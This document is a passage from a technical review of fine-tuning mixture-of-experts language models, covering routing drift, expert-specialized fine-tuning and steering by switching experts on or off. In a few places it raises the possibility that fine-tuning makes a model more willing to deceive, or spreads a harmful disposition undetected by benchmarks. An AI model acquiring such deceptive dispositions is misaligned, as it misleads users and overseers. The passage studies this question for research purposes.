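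In Jin and colleagues' derivation, the logits of unselected experts have zero gradient. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) uses the same convention, with the router's gradient passing only through the selected experts' gate weights. However, a load-balancing penalty can change every row of the router if the developer keeps it during fine-tuning. So can a softmax over all the experts without rescaling, because the logits of unselected experts then affect the gate weights of the selected ones.

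A change to the router affects more than the training text. With learning rate η, one plain gradient step on a token with hidden state x changes the logit that expert i would give another token, with hidden state x′, by

−η gᵢ(aᵢ − ā)(x · x′)

The effect is zero only if the dot product x · x′ is zero. Since hidden states share a component, a fine-tuning update on code will usually shift the logits for philosophy at least slightly.

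The model's output also doesn't determine which experts training updates. Jin and colleagues consider two experts that produce the same output for some token. Swapping one for the other leaves the prediction unchanged but sends the gradient to a different expert. Two fine-tuning runs could therefore teach the same behavior but store it in different experts, so a map of the experts involved in one run may not apply to the next.

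### Why freezing the router does not freeze routing

A frozen router keeps the same weights, but fine-tuning elsewhere in the model can change the hidden states it receives and therefore its logits. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.02 in one logit was enough to replace one expert with another.

*Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes the router in gpt-oss-20b as reading the residual stream after attention has added its update. A change to attention can therefore alter routing in the same layer, while a change to an expert can alter routing only from the next layer on. Both changes can affect later layers, where attention also carries information from each token to the tokens after it, so a tuned expert can affect a token that is never routed to it.

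In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, on 150 invented facts, freezing some of the feed-forward neurons and training the rest of the model. The inputs to the frozen neurons still changed. Attention accounted for about 49% of that change, the trainable neurons for 27%, and other frozen neurons, whose outputs changed because their own inputs had, for 24%. Freezing attention as well reduced the loss in accuracy on older tasks by 57 to 68%, depending on the numerical precision used.

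Aguilar cut the connections from trainable neurons into the frozen part of a small image classifier. The choice of which neurons to freeze then made a large difference to how much the classifier retained. With the connections left open, freezing the chosen neurons had no clear advantage over freezing random ones, and did worse when 70% of the neurons were frozen. The residual stream leaves such paths open in language models, including mixture-of-experts models. But the exact shares may not carry over to mixture-of-experts models, because only some of their experts run for each token.

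In *When Routing Reveals Membership*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMoE on scientific papers, with either a frozen or a trainable router, and tested whether routing could reveal which papers had been in the training set. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random training paper above a random paper from outside the set, so guessing gives 0.5. The result was close to 0.5 before fine-tuning and 0.661 after two passes through the data, with either router. A random projection of the same hidden states reached 0.594. Fine-tuning had therefore left a trace in the hidden states, and the frozen router's scores reflected it. This shows that training can affect routing scores even when the router is frozen, but it doesn't show that the effect changed the model's behavior.

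Routing drift can be fast when training can change the whole model. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, about 10% of the experts used for the same response changed after each update in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better answers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, add that gate weights can shift even when the selected experts stay the same. They froze the router to try to stabilize training, but this made the model less able to adapt.

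This is compatible with the finding that the most important neurons stay largely the same through post-training, because a token can switch between two experts without changing either one's average importance much. These figures also don't measure whether the experts involved in refusals or other safety-related behavior drift more or less than the rest.

### Writing to a few experts, reading from many inputs

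Methods that tune a few selected experts freeze all the other weights, so the update changes only those experts. But the model then uses the changed weights on any token that the router sends to one of those experts, whether or not the text resembles the training data.

As a hypothetical example, a model with 48 layers that uses 8 experts per token in each layer makes 48 × 8 = 384 expert calls per token. If the tuned experts receive 5% of the calls on unrelated text, each token of that text still uses them about 19 times on average.

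| Share of calls on unrelated text that go to tuned experts | Calls per token | Calls in a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 192 |
| 1% | 3.8 | 1,920 |
| 5% | 19.2 | 9,600 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B has this shape, and the real shares can be higher. Zhou and colleagues found that the model's experts enriched for one domain handled about 14% of the routing for other domains. That would be about 54 calls per token, compared with 154 on the experts' own domain.

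A sparser model can still call more experts per token. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of 128 experts in each layer, with Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which runs 11 of 512. The second model uses a smaller fraction of its experts, about 2.1% compared with 6.25%, but makes more calls per layer. One of the 11 is a shared expert that every token uses.

#### Why counting calls is not enough

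The number of calls shows how many opportunities a tuned expert has to affect a token, but not how large the effect is. If training changes the output of expert i by ΔEᵢ(x), and the hidden state and gate weights stay the same, the layer's output changes by

Σ gᵢΔEᵢ(x)

where the sum covers the tuned experts that run. A call with a gate weight of 0.02 matters less than one with a gate weight of 0.5, if the change in the expert's output is the same.

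ΔEᵢ(x) also depends on the input. As with the router, a gradient step on one hidden state changes the output of the expert's first weight matrices for another hidden state in proportion to the dot product of the two states. An expert tuned on insecure code could therefore behave almost as before on a recipe if the recipe's hidden states are nearly orthogonal to those in the training data. A neuron that is inactive on the recipe would contribute little even if training had changed its output vector.

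The changes from different calls can also reinforce or cancel each other. The sum of 19 equal-sized changes is 19 times as large as one change if they all have the same direction, but typically about √19 ≈ 4.4 times as large if their directions are random. Later layers can amplify the result or be unaffected by it. If two words were almost equally likely, even a small shift can change which one the model outputs, and that word becomes part of the context for the words that follow.

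Models can also tolerate large changes in the number of expert calls. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) ran four experts per token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead of the usual eight. Under one setting, accuracy was 81.30%, compared with 81.65% for the original model, a difference well within chance for 2,000 test items. Accuracy fell to 77.00% under another setting that also ran four experts, so the number of calls alone didn't determine the effect. These results don't show that 19 calls to a badly tuned expert would be safe, because leaving out an expert's normal contribution is different from adding a harmful one.

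### Attention, experts or both

If updates to shared parameters reach every subject, tuning attention should damage unrelated abilities more than tuning experts does. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, compared the two in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and gpt-oss-20b. They trained each model on mathematics and, separately, on classifying what a user wants. They then tested the models on the task they were trained on, on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The table gives averages over the models and tasks, and its last two columns show changes from the original models in percentage points.

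| Where training added parameters | Score on trained tasks | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 61.7% | −10.4 | −7.9 |
| Experts | 68.6% | −3.3 | −3.6 |
| Experts and router | 68.1% | −2.0 | −3.6 |
| Attention and experts | 67.0% | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Attention and experts, about twice the parameters | 64.8% | −2.2 | −2.4 |

The first four rows used roughly equal numbers of trainable parameters. Tuning only the experts taught the tasks better than tuning only attention and reduced general skill much less. Tuning both preserved even more general skill, perhaps because the combined version made a smaller addition in each place, so changing attention as well doesn't always cause more damage. In a further test on Qwen3 with a different LoRA method, for each task, tuning attention as well as the experts raised one of the two general scores and lowered the other.

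These results are weaker evidence about routing than the labels suggest. In this comparison, "experts" means one low-rank branch added to each layer, which runs alongside the whole group of experts and processes every token, like a small shared expert. The results show that it matters whether training changes attention or the feed-forward part of the layer, but not that routing kept the update away from unrelated text.

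The learning rate may also explain part of the gap. Li, Ye and colleagues chose the rate that gave the best score on the trained task, without considering the general tests. For Qwen3 on the classification task, that rate was ten times higher for attention than for the expert branch, and a higher rate can cause more forgetting. Rates for different kinds of update aren't directly comparable, so we can't tell how much of the gap the learning rate explains.

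#### Updates that follow the routing

A second comparison in the same study is more relevant because it includes updates that apply to a token only when the router selects the corresponding expert. All four versions also trained the router.

| Form of the update | Score on trained tasks | Change in MMLU-Pro | Change in IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch per layer, used by every token | 68.4% | −0.5 | −3.7 |
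| One branch per expert | 64.7% | −5.0 | −4.6 |
| Changes to each expert's own weights, rank 1 | 68.5% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Changes to each expert's own weights, rank 2 | 69.1% | −0.9 | −3.4 |

Small changes to the experts' own weights worked best overall. Routing can't be the main reason, because separate branches for each expert also followed the routing and did worse than a single branch that every token used. Li, Ye and colleagues suggest that changing an expert's own weights works well because it reuses what the expert has already learned.

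Small differences in these tables may be noise. The first row here and the "experts and router" row of the previous table describe the same settings, but their MMLU-Pro changes are −0.5 and −2.0. A difference of one or two points on that test therefore means little, but the gap between −3.3 and −10.4 is much harder to explain as noise.

General tests such as MMLU-Pro don't measure dispositions, so they could miss a model that keeps all its knowledge but becomes more willing to deceive. A lower score shows that training affected unrelated abilities, but a stable score doesn't show that a new behavior stayed within the domain it was trained in.

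### How much each kind of tuning shifts routing

Wang, Li and Li (2026), in *Exploiting Structural Memorization for Expert Pathway Recovery in Distributed Fine-Tuning*, measured how fine-tuning affects routing. They froze the routers and used LoRA to tune only attention, only the experts' feed-forward networks, or both. They trained Mixtral on programming tasks and OLMoE on medical guidelines. They calculated the share of tokens routed to each expert in every layer before and after training.

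Tuning only attention changed expert use most, and tuning only the feed-forward networks changed it least. When training included attention, the changes were concentrated in the first four and last eight of Mixtral's 32 layers, and in the first three and last five of OLMoE's 16. The changes from tuning only the feed-forward networks were spread more evenly, with slightly more in the later layers.

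The structure of the models explains part of this. The first router's input is the token's embedding plus the output of the first attention step. If the embeddings and attention weights stay frozen, tuning the experts can't change first-layer routing for the same text. It can change second-layer routing only through the output of the first layer's experts. Tuning attention directly changes the input to the router in every layer, and these changes can build up from one layer to the next.

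The number of trained parameters doesn't explain the difference. In Mixtral, LoRA at the same rank adds about 17 times as many parameters to a layer's eight experts as to its attention matrices, yet tuning the experts changed routing less. But all three versions used the same learning rate, so they may not have learned the task equally well, and a version that learned less would probably also change routing less.

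Tokens can also switch experts with little change in the total number each expert processes. If "dose" moves from expert 1 to expert 2 and "patient" moves from expert 2 to expert 1, both experts may process as many tokens as before. Feed-forward tuning could therefore redirect more tokens than the small change in totals suggests.

The two studies used different models and tasks, and neither tested whether tuning attention damages general skill by disturbing routing. Li, Ye and colleagues also found that tuning attention and experts together preserved general skill fairly well, although Wang, Li and Li found marked routing changes whenever training included attention. A model may therefore be able to change its routes without losing much ability. Tuning an expert can also change what a model does while its routes stay the same.

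## Fine-tuning only selected experts

If a developer freezes everything except a few experts, fine-tuning can change only those experts' weights. But the developer still has to choose the experts, and they may be too small a part of the model to learn the task. Most current methods build on expert-specialized fine-tuning (ESFT), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek published in July 2024.

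### Training the experts a task already uses

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, start with a sample of the task's training data, 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens each. They run the unmodified model on it and give every routed expert in every layer a relevance score. One version, ESFT-Gate, uses the expert's average gate weight. The other, ESFT-Token, uses its share of the layer's selections. If the router picks K experts for each of T tokens, and expert i is among them for nᵢ tokens, its score is

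rᵢ = nᵢ / (KT)

The ESFT-Token scores in a layer therefore add up to 1. ESFT selects the highest-scoring experts in each layer, in order, until their scores add up to at least a threshold p. If p is 0.2 and the highest scores are 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04, it selects the first three. Training updates only these experts and freezes everything else, including the other experts, the router and attention. The router can still send tokens to any expert during and after training.

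ESFT-Token used a threshold of 0.2, so the trained experts handle only about a fifth of the routed expert calls on the task itself, and frozen experts handle the rest.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested ESFT on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They trained the model separately on mathematics, on Python code and on four less familiar tasks: turning requests to home appliances into structured data, summarizing customer-service calls, predicting court judgments, and translating Cherokee into English. Depending on the task, ESFT trained an average of 2 to 15 of the 64 routed experts per layer. The table gives averages over eight tests of the trained tasks and seven general tests of knowledge, common sense and instruction following.

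| Method | Trained tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 33.6 | 62.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 |
| ESFT-Token | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| ESFT-Gate | 50.2 | 60.6 |

Models trained with ESFT learned the tasks almost as well as fully fine-tuned models and lost less general ability. Nearly all the improvement was in mathematics and the four unfamiliar tasks, since no method raised the code scores much.

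Half of the training data in these runs was general instruction data, which the researchers added to limit forgetting. The advantage of ESFT was larger with only task data, where ESFT-Token scored 62.3 on the general tests, compared with 58.5 for full fine-tuning and 55.0 for LoRA. After training on the four unfamiliar tasks alone, the model's average on mathematics and code fell from 40.5 to 39.7 with ESFT-Token, to 31.5 with full fine-tuning, and to 28.1 with LoRA.

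Part of this protection may come from ESFT's lower learning rate, since lower rates usually cause less forgetting. ESFT's rate was a third of the rate used for full fine-tuning and a tenth of the rate used for LoRA. The researchers chose these rates by a search.

### How much the choice of experts matters

The same study also trained randomly chosen experts, keeping the number per layer the same. The average score on the trained tasks fell by 2.8 points for ESFT-Token and 4.4 points for ESFT-Gate. Most of this loss came from Cherokee translation, which fell by 13.5 and 20.4 points. The other seven tests fell by only about 1.4 and 2.2 points on average. Cherokee has its own script, and a random choice probably missed the few experts that process it.

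Training random experts therefore achieved roughly three quarters or more of the improvement and beat LoRA on average. Choosing relevant experts helps, but many others can learn most of these tasks. Wang, Chen and colleagues report the random experts' scores only on the trained tasks, so we don't know whether choosing relevant experts protects general ability better than choosing any small group.

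Their comparison of different parts of the model suggests that routing explains only some of the protection. These results use the ESFT-Token selection.

| Trained parts | Trained parameters | Trained tasks | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant routed experts | 1.4 billion | 49.4 | 61.5 |
| Shared experts only | 0.45 billion | 47.4 | 61.2 |
| All shared parameters | 1.3 billion | 49.0 | 60.0 |
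| Relevant routed experts and all shared parameters | 2.7 billion | 50.8 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 15.7 billion | 51.0 | 58.8 |

Training only the shared experts preserved general ability almost as well as ESFT did. Shared experts process every token, so routing can't have kept the update away from unrelated text. The small size of the update may explain much of the preserved ability. Which parameters are trained also seems to matter, because training 1.3 billion shared parameters lowered general ability by 1.5 points more than training 1.4 billion parameters in relevant experts. This fits Li, Ye and colleagues' finding that tuning attention alone damaged general skill the most.

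#### Other models and ways of choosing

Manzoni (2026), in *MoE-Sieve*, found that selecting experts had a similar effect in OLMoE. LoRA on the most-used quarter of the experts in each layer scored 30.4% on GSM8K, the same as LoRA on all of them, while a random quarter scored 27.9%. Even the most-used eighth scored higher than the random quarter, at 29.1%. Across OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and three tasks, tuning the most-used quarter always came within one percentage point of tuning every expert. However, Manzoni also trained attention, the router and any shared experts in every run, so the updates were not confined to the chosen experts.

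In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) chose experts without any task data, in models that process images and text. They passed each expert's row of the router matrix through the output layer, as if it were a hidden state, to find the ten tokens that best matched the row. They kept the expert if at least nine of those tokens related to the domain. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, this selected 2,768 experts for mathematics and 1,103 for medicine, with almost no overlap.

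They also tried two random selections of the same size, one drawn from the whole model and one drawn only from experts the method had rejected. On mathematics, the chosen experts reached 64.6% and the whole-model draw reached 60.8%, but the rejected experts did as well as the chosen ones. This is hard to explain if relevance to mathematics is what matters, because the whole-model draw would have included many supposed math experts and still did worse. On medicine and satellite imagery, the chosen experts did better than either random group.

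In a further test by Marsili and colleagues, training only the chosen experts gave 52.2% on mathematics. Training the router as well raised this to 63.4%, and also training attention and the output layer raised it to 66.1%. Restricting training to the chosen experts therefore made the task much harder to learn in this model, whereas it reduced performance only slightly in DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

Whole experts may not be the best unit to train either. *From Experts to Sub-experts* (2026) selected parts of experts to train and beat ESFT by about 0.6 points on a medical benchmark and 0.7 on a scientific one. The gains are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that one expert contains neurons important to different domains.

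### Tuning the router first

ESFT assumes that the experts a task uses most are the ones most relevant to it. *Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that load balancing can make this assumption wrong. Suppose one OLMoE expert is best at copying names from a passage, and the router would ideally use it for 30% of all tokens. An even share is 12.5%, so load balancing pushes the router to send more than half of those tokens to other experts. Counting selections would then overstate how relevant those other experts are to the task.

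To solve this, they first train only the router on the task, so it learns to select experts whose outputs reduce the error. They then count the tuned router's selections with the ESFT-Token formula and choose as many experts per layer as the model runs per token. In the second stage, they train those experts and freeze everything else.

This search can overlook experts because, in these models, a token gives no direct training signal to the experts it doesn't use. Such an expert can enter the selection only if other experts' scores fall or training on other tokens raises its own.

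The researchers used the method to improve context faithfulness, which means answering from the supplied text even when it contradicts what the model learned earlier. In one example, a passage about the Moon landing gives the mission commander's name as Paul, so the faithful answer to "Who first walked on the Moon?" is "Paul". They call the full method context-faithful expert fine-tuning (CEFT). The table shows the average percentage of exactly correct answers across five question-answering datasets, two of which contain altered facts.

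| Model | Untuned | Router only | Full fine-tuning | ESFT | CEFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 27.7 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 77.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.7 | 73.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| MiniCPM-MoE | 40.2 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| Mixtral | 19.0 | 56.5 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 64.6 |

Changing only the router produced most of the improvement, so the untuned experts could already do most of what the tests required. This doesn't show that those experts specialize in using supplied context, because router tuning also raised OLMoE's accuracy from 56.6% to 89.0% on MemoTrap, a test that needs no supplied context.

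Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. An untuned chat model that replies in a full sentence gets no credit under exact-match scoring. In a summarization test, router tuning raised MiniCPM-MoE's score on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences, from 1.8 to 11.6. Its score on METEOR, which allows looser matches, fell slightly, from 35.6 to 34.8. A change in length or style would explain these results better than an improvement in the use of context.

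#### Does load balancing hide the right experts?

The most direct evidence on this question is the comparison between CEFT and ESFT, which differ by only 0.2 to 1.5 points. If load balancing had badly distorted ESFT's choice of experts, we would expect a larger gap. CEFT did retain more general knowledge than full fine-tuning. After training on NQ-Swap, one of the datasets with altered facts, OLMoE's MMLU score fell from 50.5% to 43.6% with CEFT and to 32.1% with full fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues did not report MMLU scores for ESFT.

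Load balancing also leaves routing uneven on individual tasks. Manzoni found that the busiest quarter of OLMoE's experts received an average of 53% of the expert calls in a layer, and up to 75% on a task that involved writing database queries. Manzoni's explanation is that balancing evens out each expert's total use over the whole model but not use within a layer. As evidence, Manzoni reports that use within a layer was 4.0 to 4.9 times as uneven as the totals.

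But experts with the same number in different layers are unrelated, so adding their counts across L layers reduces the relative unevenness by a factor of about √L. That factor is 4.0 for OLMoE's 16 layers and 4.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE's 24. Manzoni found these same ratios for the two models, so they are not evidence that training balances experts across layers. A simpler explanation is that balancing applies to the mixed text of pretraining, so the model can still use experts unevenly on a single task.

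#### Learning user preferences

Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, used the same two stages to teach OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to follow user preferences. Each training example paired a system message stating the preferences, such as a formal style or an audience of beginners, with a response that followed them.

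The study tested the models on new preferences in the same format. Qwen's METEOR score (on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.31 to 0.35 after router tuning and to 0.37 after expert tuning. Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model with a similar total size, also reached 0.37 after fine-tuning. In Mixtral, expert tuning contributed more than router tuning did. The study did not compare the method with ESFT or with full fine-tuning of the same models, so it doesn't show whether tuning the router first led to a better choice of experts.

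The researchers then used a crosscoder to look for what training had added. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns features from two models at once and can pick out those found mainly in one of them. In one layer of Qwen, 157 of the crosscoder's 65,536 features belonged mainly to the personalized model. Different features tended to involve different experts. For example, one feature responded to descriptions of the audience's expertise, and 52% of the tokens that activated it went to a single expert.

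However, 82% of these Qwen features responded mainly to the system message and not to the answer, so they may represent a user's stated preference more than the model's tendency to act on it. An expert could process such requests while the changes that produce the right style are elsewhere in the model.

### Experts linked to correct answers

Frequent use can be a poor guide to relevance even without load balancing, because a task may make heavy use of experts that handle punctuation or common words. In *TEXAS*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead looked for experts that ran more often when the untuned model answered correctly than when it failed. On new questions, these experts in OLMoE ran 4.7 percentage points more often for correct answers than for wrong ones, compared with 2.1 points for experts chosen by frequency. Their activity may partly reflect how easy a question is, since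 the questions the model answered correctly and those it failed also differ in difficulty.

TEXAS trains every expert with LoRA, not just these experts. It gives slightly more weight to answer tokens that use success-linked experts, but only on questions the untuned model had failed. Averaged over six tests, it beat ESFT by 1.8 to 2.0 points in three models. ESFT beat ordinary LoRA on all experts by 0.6 to 1.0 points, and in OLMoE it trained only an eighth as many parameters. This version of ESFT used LoRA and also trained the router. Giving extra weight to tokens that used frequent experts instead led to an average of 25.1 over three tests in OLMoE, compared with 27.0 for success-linked experts and 23.8 for ordinary LoRA.

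These results suggest that ESFT's measure of relevance can miss useful experts, and that a method can identify experts well without confining the update to them. The gaps are modest, though, and the researchers report that they trained each ablation variant only once, so the error ranges for those variants reflect variation in the answers, not across training runs.

### Switching off the chosen experts

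None of these studies tested for clean removal by switching off the tuned experts in a model where only those experts had changed.

Bai and colleagues set the gate weights of the context-faithful experts to zero in models with a tuned router and unchanged experts. Exact-match accuracy on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM-MoE. Masking an equal number of the experts that the original router preferred reduced accuracy less. But the tuned router uses the context-faithful experts most, so masking them removes a large part of each layer's output. Without scores on other tasks, we can't tell whether the models became less faithful to context in particular or got worse in general.

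Deng and colleagues tuned all the experts in OLMoE, then masked at most two per layer. They trained a separate version for each test.

| Test | Untuned model | Tuned model | Random experts masked | Frequent experts masked | Success-linked experts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 4.7 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.8 | 13.8 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 9.2 |
| MBPP (code) | 3.9 | 13.8 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 7.6 |
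| IFEval (instructions) | 16.8 | 26.9 | 25.6 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

On GSM8K, masking about 3% of the experts removed about nine tenths of the model's gain from fine-tuning. The tuned model therefore depends heavily on these experts, but fine-tuning also changed all the others, so the new skill is not necessarily stored in the masked ones. On HumanEval, masking lowered the score below that of the untuned model, so it removed ability the model had before fine-tuning. The study tested each masked model only on the task it was trained for, so the effect of masking on other abilities is unknown.

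Islam and colleagues tested the opposite direction by raising the router's scores for preference-related experts in the untuned models. This moved the models' predictions closer to those of the personalized versions than boosting random experts did, so the preference-related experts can contribute to personalized behavior. The experiment doesn't establish the claim in the paper's introduction that these experts are necessary for it, because other experts might have the same effect when these are off.

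A developer who has used ESFT can remove the behavior more simply by restoring the original weights of the tuned experts, which recovers the original model exactly because everything else stayed frozen. After CEFT, the developer would also have to restore the router if the tuned router was still in use. But this kind of removal doesn't depend on routing. Deleting a LoRA addition from a dense model also restores the original, however widely the behavior had spread.

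### Retained skill and confined dispositions

These studies provide good evidence that a few experts can learn a task and that freezing the rest can protect other skills. They did not test whether the trained behavior appears on unrelated prompts. Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how well the model trained on appliance commands still did on general tests, but not whether it also started to answer ordinary questions with structured data. Manzoni, and Deng and colleagues, tested each model only on the task it had learned, and Manzoni lists safety and instruction following among the areas left untested.

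When researchers tested beyond the training data, the behavior carried over to related tasks. After Bai and colleagues tuned a router on one question-answering dataset, the model also improved on the others. Islam and colleagues trained on preferences stated in a system message and found smaller gains on tasks where the model had to infer a user's preferences from past writing. Both teams wanted this generalization, but a harmful disposition could generalize in the same way, though neither experiment tested prompts unrelated to the training task.

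An exam score can miss the spread of a disposition if none of the questions would bring it out. A model trained on passages with altered facts might learn to trust any document, including a medical leaflet with a dangerous error. MMLU questions come without documents, so the model's score could stay the same even if it would repeat the error to a patient.

An average can also hide changes in the model's answers on the exam itself. ESFT-Token lowered DeepSeek-V2-Lite's average MMLU score from 57.5% to 57.1%. The exam has 14,042 questions, so this is a net loss of about 56 correct answers. The model could have lost 56 and gained none, or lost 556 and gained 500. The score doesn't distinguish these cases or show whether the new errors have anything in common.

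The more experts different subjects share, the more often unrelated text will use the tuned ones. The tasks in the ESFT study shared almost none of their six most-used experts. But three of those tasks were in Chinese and another involved Cherokee, so much of that separation may come from language and script. Two subjects discussed in English could share far more experts.

To test whether a disposition stays confined, researchers would have to train it into chosen experts and look for it in open-ended answers on other subjects, as some have since done with misaligned data. They would also need to record how often the router selected the tuned experts for those answers. If the disposition did not appear, researchers could then tell whether the router had not selected those experts or had selected them without triggering the disposition.

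## Whether dispositions have their own experts

A disposition such as relying on a supplied document can appear in answers on any subject, so counting which experts run on medicine or code won't show whether the disposition has its own experts. Researchers instead compare which experts run on inputs that share a subject but differ in the behavior. They then change the routing to see whether the experts they found affect what the model does.

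### Comparing paired inputs

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, score each expert by how much more often it runs in one set of inputs than in the other:

Δ = A₁/N₁ − A₂/N₂

Here A₁ and A₂ are the numbers of tokens in each set that use the expert, and N₁ and N₂ are the sets' total token counts. An expert that runs on 3,000 of 20,000 tokens in the first set and 1,000 of 20,000 in the second scores 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. They prefer this difference to a ratio because an expert that runs 50 times in one set and once in the other has a huge ratio, even though it rarely runs.

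The second step changes the router's scores as the model generates text. To switch an expert on, the method raises its score just above the highest in the layer, and to switch one off, it lowers the score just below the lowest. The router then picks the top k as usual. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −1, switching on expert 4 displaces expert 2, so experts 1 and 4 run with gate weights of about 0.5 each. The change applies to every token, whether or not the behavior is relevant to it.

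### Faithfulness to a supplied document

To study faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues built pairs of inputs from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. One input had the passage and the question, and the other had only the question. They counted expert use only on the question's tokens, so the words were identical and only the context differed. Expert use differed most in the middle layers.

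They then steered six models toward the document and ran five tests of faithfulness. Three use documents with altered facts, one uses documents with the answer removed, and one uses documents that contradict each other. A sixth test, MCTest, has ordinary multiple-choice questions and was the control. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five faithfulness tests.

| Model | Experts switched on or off | Faithfulness, before and after | MCTest, before and after |
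|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 500 of 6,144 | 57.8, 68.6 | 95, 95 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 105 of 4,608 | 56.2, 66.8 | 95, 98 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 85 of 512 | 44.6, 52.8 | 98, 95 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 60 of 768 | 57.4, 63.6 | 96, 92 |
| Mixtral | 110 of 256 | 56.6, 60.8 | 95, 88 |
| OLMoE | 50 of 1,024 | 62.6, 65.8 | 84, 83 |

Scores rose in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was on a test with altered facts, where Mixtral's score rose from 47% to 74%. But the same steering lowered Mixtral's score from 49% to 28% on the test where the right response is to say that the document has no answer. Faithfulness in these tests involves at least two skills, and steering improved one while worsening the other. Steering Mixtral also required changes to 43% of its experts, which is hard to describe as a specialized group.

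Nearly all the changes switched experts off. In Qwen3 and OLMoE, every change switched off an expert that ran more often without a document. The gains in these two models therefore came from switching off experts associated with answering from memory. They don't show that a separate group of experts is responsible for using documents.

Fayyaz and colleagues did not test whether switching off the same number of random experts would give similar results, so some of the gain might come from disrupting the model's recall in general. MCTest wouldn't detect that, because its questions are about a supplied story. Asking factual questions without a document would have been a better control. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned experts for faithfulness and found that masking their chosen experts hurt more than masking others, but only after they had retrained the router to favor the chosen ones.

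### How much routing depends on the behavior

If dispositions had their own experts, changing how a model responds should noticeably change its routing. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) found that routing changes much less in this case than when the topic changes. They gave models coding and translation requests, with and without a condition that leads to a refusal. The Jensen-Shannon divergence in routing between the two versions was 0.035 for one task and 0.010 for the other, while switching between coding and translation changed routing far more. In a second test, they had three models process prewritten refusals and prewritten compliant answers. Expert use was more similar between a refusal and a compliant answer to the same request than between refusals of two different requests.

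This is evidence against large groups of experts that run only for one way of responding, but not against small ones. Qwen3-30B-A3B makes 384 expert calls per token. If refusing always replaced one particular expert in one layer, the other 383 calls would stay the same, and an overall measure of divergence would barely change. Fayyaz and colleagues looked for such experts by ranking them individually.

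Even a consistent difference in use doesn't show whether an expert matters. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested four usage statistics in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, including how often an expert runs and how large its output is. They removed the highest-ranked active expert and then the lowest-ranked one at 200 token positions for each statistic and layer. None of the statistics reliably predicted which removal would worsen the model's prediction more.

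One reason is that these models are highly redundant. When Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts in a single OLMoE layer, perplexity rose by less than 9% in each of the five early and middle layers they tested, but by 54% in the last layer. An expert could therefore contribute to a behavior and still appear unimportant when removed alone. Their statistics measure general use, not differences between paired inputs, so the study doesn't refute paired detection. But it does mean that detection alone is weak evidence and that most of the evidence has to come from the intervention.

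### Reasoning habits that recur across subjects

The best evidence that routing can follow a way of responding across subjects comes from a study of the steps in a model's reasoning. In *Routes of Reasoning*, Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) collected 1,980 solutions by Qwen3-30B-A3B to problems from six datasets covering mathematics, code, science, general knowledge and common sense. They used GPT-5.5 to label each sentence or clause as planning, executing a step, restating, recalling a fact, reflecting or concluding. For each label in each dataset, they then ranked experts by how much more often than usual each expert ran.

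In the layer with the clearest pattern, expert rankings for the same behavior in different datasets had an average correlation of 0.73, while rankings for different behaviors had a correlation of −0.11. For planning, reflection and conclusion, six of the top ten experts were the same in all six datasets. A disposition that appears across subjects would need this kind of consistency, which the domain preferences in earlier studies don't provide.

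Wording might explain some of this, since reflection often starts with "Wait" and planning with "Let's". Wang, Fayyaz and Peng tested this by dropping the first five tokens of each segment and measuring how well the top ten experts from one dataset could pick out the same behavior in another. The average fell only from 0.77 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Later words in the segment could still contribute, but classifiers that used the router's scores also did better than those that used only the text.

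These behaviors also use other experts. The top ten received 15 to 23% of the routing weight in their layer, two to three times an even share, and the other 118 received the rest.

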